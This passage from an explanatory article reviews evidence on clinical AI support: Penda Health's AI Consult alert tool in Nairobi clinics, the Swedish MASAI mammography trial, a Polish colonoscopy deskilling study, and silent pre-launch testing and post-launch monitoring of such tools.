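| Doctor alone | 80% | 75% | 78.5% |
| AI for complete records, doctor for thin ones | 90% | 75% | 85.5% |

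In this invented example, dividing the patients between the AI and the doctor could work better than using either alone, even if no doctor ever combined her opinion with the AI's correctly. If the hospital had tested them only on complete records, the AI would have scored ten points higher than the doctor, and the hospital would have given it every patient.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, as long as that person prevents rare but very serious errors. None of these trials measured whether doctors catch such errors, so a hospital would have to check that its own doctors do.

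Dividing patients this way also requires someone to recognise when a record is incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues' system assigns cases based on the AI's own prediction, which can't reflect a history that the AI never received. Often only someone who has spoken to the patient knows what is missing from the record.

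## What trials in working clinics have found

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes as they type. The clinician sees the patient and makes the decisions, including whether to act on the possible errors the tool flags. Most experiments on clinician review instead test whether a person can catch an AI's errors. Two large studies have tested AI Consult on real patients, both with a comparison group, which the Boston clinic study of AMIE lacked.

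### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised year and see patients on their own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool developed. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs by itself. When the clinician finishes one part of the record (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends what she has typed so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

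- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change anything.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

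The tool could raise that alert because the heart rate was in the record. It has no information about a rash, a cough or what a parent said unless the clinician types it in. Penda set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs are missing. In early testing it also showed red alerts for missing parts of the history. Korom and colleagues thought these requests were reasonable, but there were so many that Penda loosened the threshold. As a result, a missing temperature is more likely to trigger a red alert than a missing history, although older studies suggest that clinicians can make most diagnoses from the history.

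### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. The first two columns are approximations calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

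| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to make a real difference between groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced these reductions. However, it makes the error rates unreliable.

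OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians, and took part in the analysis and writing. The physicians didn't know which visits had involved AI, which reduces the risk of bias. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

### No clear effect on patients in the 2026 trial

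Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

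The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, though Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

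The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. Zimmerman saw 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while Pipeline saw 2% and 13%. In a hypothetical example, treatment fails at one clinic for 30 of 1,000 patients with AI (3%) and 16 of 400 without it (4%), and at another for 3 of 400 with AI (0.75%) and 10 of 1,000 without it (1%). The failure rate is lower with AI at both clinics but higher overall, at 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) compared with 26 of 1,400 (1.9%), because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures are more common.

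The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures, but a modest benefit is still possible. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The notes did improve. The family physicians also rated 2,000 records, and with AI the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the treatment plan 71% higher.

### Why better records didn't mean fewer failures

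The physicians in the 2025 study found a treatment error in more than half of visits without AI, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors evidently caused no visible harm within two weeks. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and many of those illnesses clear up on their own. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold counts as a treatment error, but the patient still recovers. Patients may even prefer to get the antibiotic. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

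Treatment failures are rare, so a trial needs many patients to detect a reduction. In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented diagnostic errors in about 55 of every 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the rate from 2% to about 1.7%. A trial would need about 76,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, or about 114,000 if it allowed for patients sharing a clinician as Agweyu's team did. The team planned for 9,000 because it was looking for a much larger drop, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

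Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than in the care. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. If two clinical officers each press on a patient's abdomen and find nothing wrong, but only one writes it down because of an alert, a physician reading the notes will think that officer did a better examination, even though the care was the same. The largest reduction in errors was in history and examination, where ratings depend most on what the clinician wrote. Fuller notes can also improve diagnosis ratings, because one of the faults physicians could mark was a diagnosis too specific for the documentation to support.

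Agweyu and colleagues also checked some specific decisions and found no clear improvement with AI. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with AI and 46% without. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with AI and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Neither difference was significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients.

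Longer notes can't explain all of the results, though. In the 2025 study, physicians found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group. In the trial, antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient with AI, while the LLM cost 4 cents. Some of the care probably improved, but neither study could measure well by how much.

The control group may also have learned from the tool. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI rated any part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinical officers who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The trial began four days after that study ended, at nearly the same clinics. If some officers who had used the tool were in the trial's control group, any habits they had picked up would have reduced the difference between the groups.

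### Alerts that clinicians ignored

An alert can prevent an error only if the clinician acts on it. In the trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged whether the clinical officer's response was justified.

| What the clinical officer did | Visits | Response judged unjustified |
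|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |

The clinicians here followed the advice too little, and radiologists who saw an AI's predictions for chest X-rays also gave them too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which clinicians follow advice too readily.

The 716 unjustified responses may not all have been mistakes. A clinical officer may have known that a medicine was out of stock, or that the patient couldn't afford a test, without writing it down. Wrong alerts can also lead clinicians to ignore later ones. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient couldn't keep medicine down. Njeri said she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

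Penda tracked ignored alerts by measuring the share of visits in which the AI's last check of any part of the record was still red. At the start of the 2025 study, this share was 35% to 40% in both the AI group, whose clinicians could see the alerts, and the comparison group, whose clinicians could not. Managers then showed clinical officers how their rates compared with their colleagues' and chose experienced users in each clinic to coach the others. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

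The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which was not significant, and 16% afterwards. Penda also made the software faster during the first month, so coaching may not account for the whole improvement. A clinic that installs the same model without the coaching and the faster software might see little benefit.

An ignored or unseen alert can also have serious consequences. One infant in the AI group, who had vomiting, a fever and low oxygen, died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because Penda wasn't yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them and the pop-ups weren't appearing reliably.

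### Breast screening, where every patient has the same images

AI Consult depends on what a busy clinician chooses to write. Screening mammograms are much more uniform, with two standard X-ray views of each breast, and in the Swedish MASAI trial all the images also came from one manufacturer's machines. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

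| Risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, with suspicious areas marked |

Radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the software's marks, which were hidden at first. But they could see the risk score from the start, so they didn't form their first opinion entirely without AI.

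The best test of a screening programme is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. A reviewer can't make this number look better by writing fuller notes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

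| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if this rate was no more than 20% higher than with the usual method, and the top of the range was just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI is about as safe as the usual method or better, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

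Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on this, reporting that about half of the increase in cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue was in the high-grade type, with no increase in the lowest grade.

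The trial also handled missing inputs safely. Two radiologists read the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse, 0.6% of those assigned to AI, in the usual way. If an image was poor, radiologists could ask the woman to come back for another. In Google's Thai eye-screening study, by contrast, patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that getting started mostly means adding the software to existing systems. That may be true of the technical work, but 14 of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images. Regions with less experienced radiologists or different machines would still need to check their own results.

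### Do reviewers keep their skills?

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at the task without it, and so worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

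The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

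Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that workload could explain the drop, because colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was probably larger, since the researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas with or without AI. Sánchez adds that the study compared only two short periods in one country, so the season or the mix of patients could also have contributed.

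The missed adenomas may not have been the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers in the first and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they see the whole bowel lining. They don't consider this harmful if hospitals keep the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

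The Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it, and say that trials now need to establish whether the effect is real. If it is, studies may have overstated the benefit of the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had lowered detection in those trials' control groups by six points, as it may have in Poland, the true gain would be about two points.

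AI Consult seemed to have the opposite effect, because clinicians made fewer of the errors that trigger red alerts as they gained experience with it. This may be because they decide first and then receive feedback, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still searching. But Penda's clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Korom and colleagues didn't test the clinicians with the tool switched off.

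### Measuring accuracy before and after launch

A hospital can find out how a tool performs on its own patients by running it silently before clinicians use it. The software receives live data, with the usual gaps, and logs its output without showing it to anyone. Staff later compare the output with the confirmed diagnoses, which it can't have influenced because it was hidden. For example, a hospital could have used a silent trial of the original Epic Sepsis Model to learn whether the model detected sepsis before the hospital's doctors did.

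In Penda's 2025 study, AI Consult also checked the notes of clinicians in the comparison group but hid the alerts. Penda needed those hidden alerts to learn that the visible ones were making so little difference at first. Korom and colleagues also compared the colour of the AI's final check with the physicians' ratings. The table uses visits from both groups to show how often physicians found an error.

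| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Physicians found diagnostic errors more than twice as often in visits with a red result for diagnosis as in those with a green one. But they still found an error in one in five visits with a green result, so a green result is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error, so a clinician who had failed to order a necessary test could not rely on the tool to point it out.

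Silent running can't show whether clinicians will correct the AI's errors or follow its good advice, because they don't see either. It can also keep useful warnings from clinicians. A young adult in the comparison group with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the tool had logged several hidden red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. Penda's reviewers thought the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts. But about 40% of visits in that group ended with at least one red result, so red alerts alone did not distinguish this patient from many others.

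Monitoring has to continue after launch to catch problems that testing missed. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the AI's responses often arrived too late to be useful because so many clinics were now calling the model at once. Engineers changed the software, and the average response time fell below three seconds. Data can also change without warning. For example, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the 2025 study's data after 9 April. During the randomised trial, a configuration error gave some of the control group access to the AI.

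A hospital should therefore track how often each input is missing, as well as how often the tool is right. If the tool is right about 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients with confirmed diagnoses. If a fifth of patients have incomplete records, measuring accuracy just as precisely for that group would take about 1,250 patients overall. Primary care clinics would find this harder, because many of their patients recover without a confirmed diagnosis. Penda relied on physicians' ratings of the records instead.
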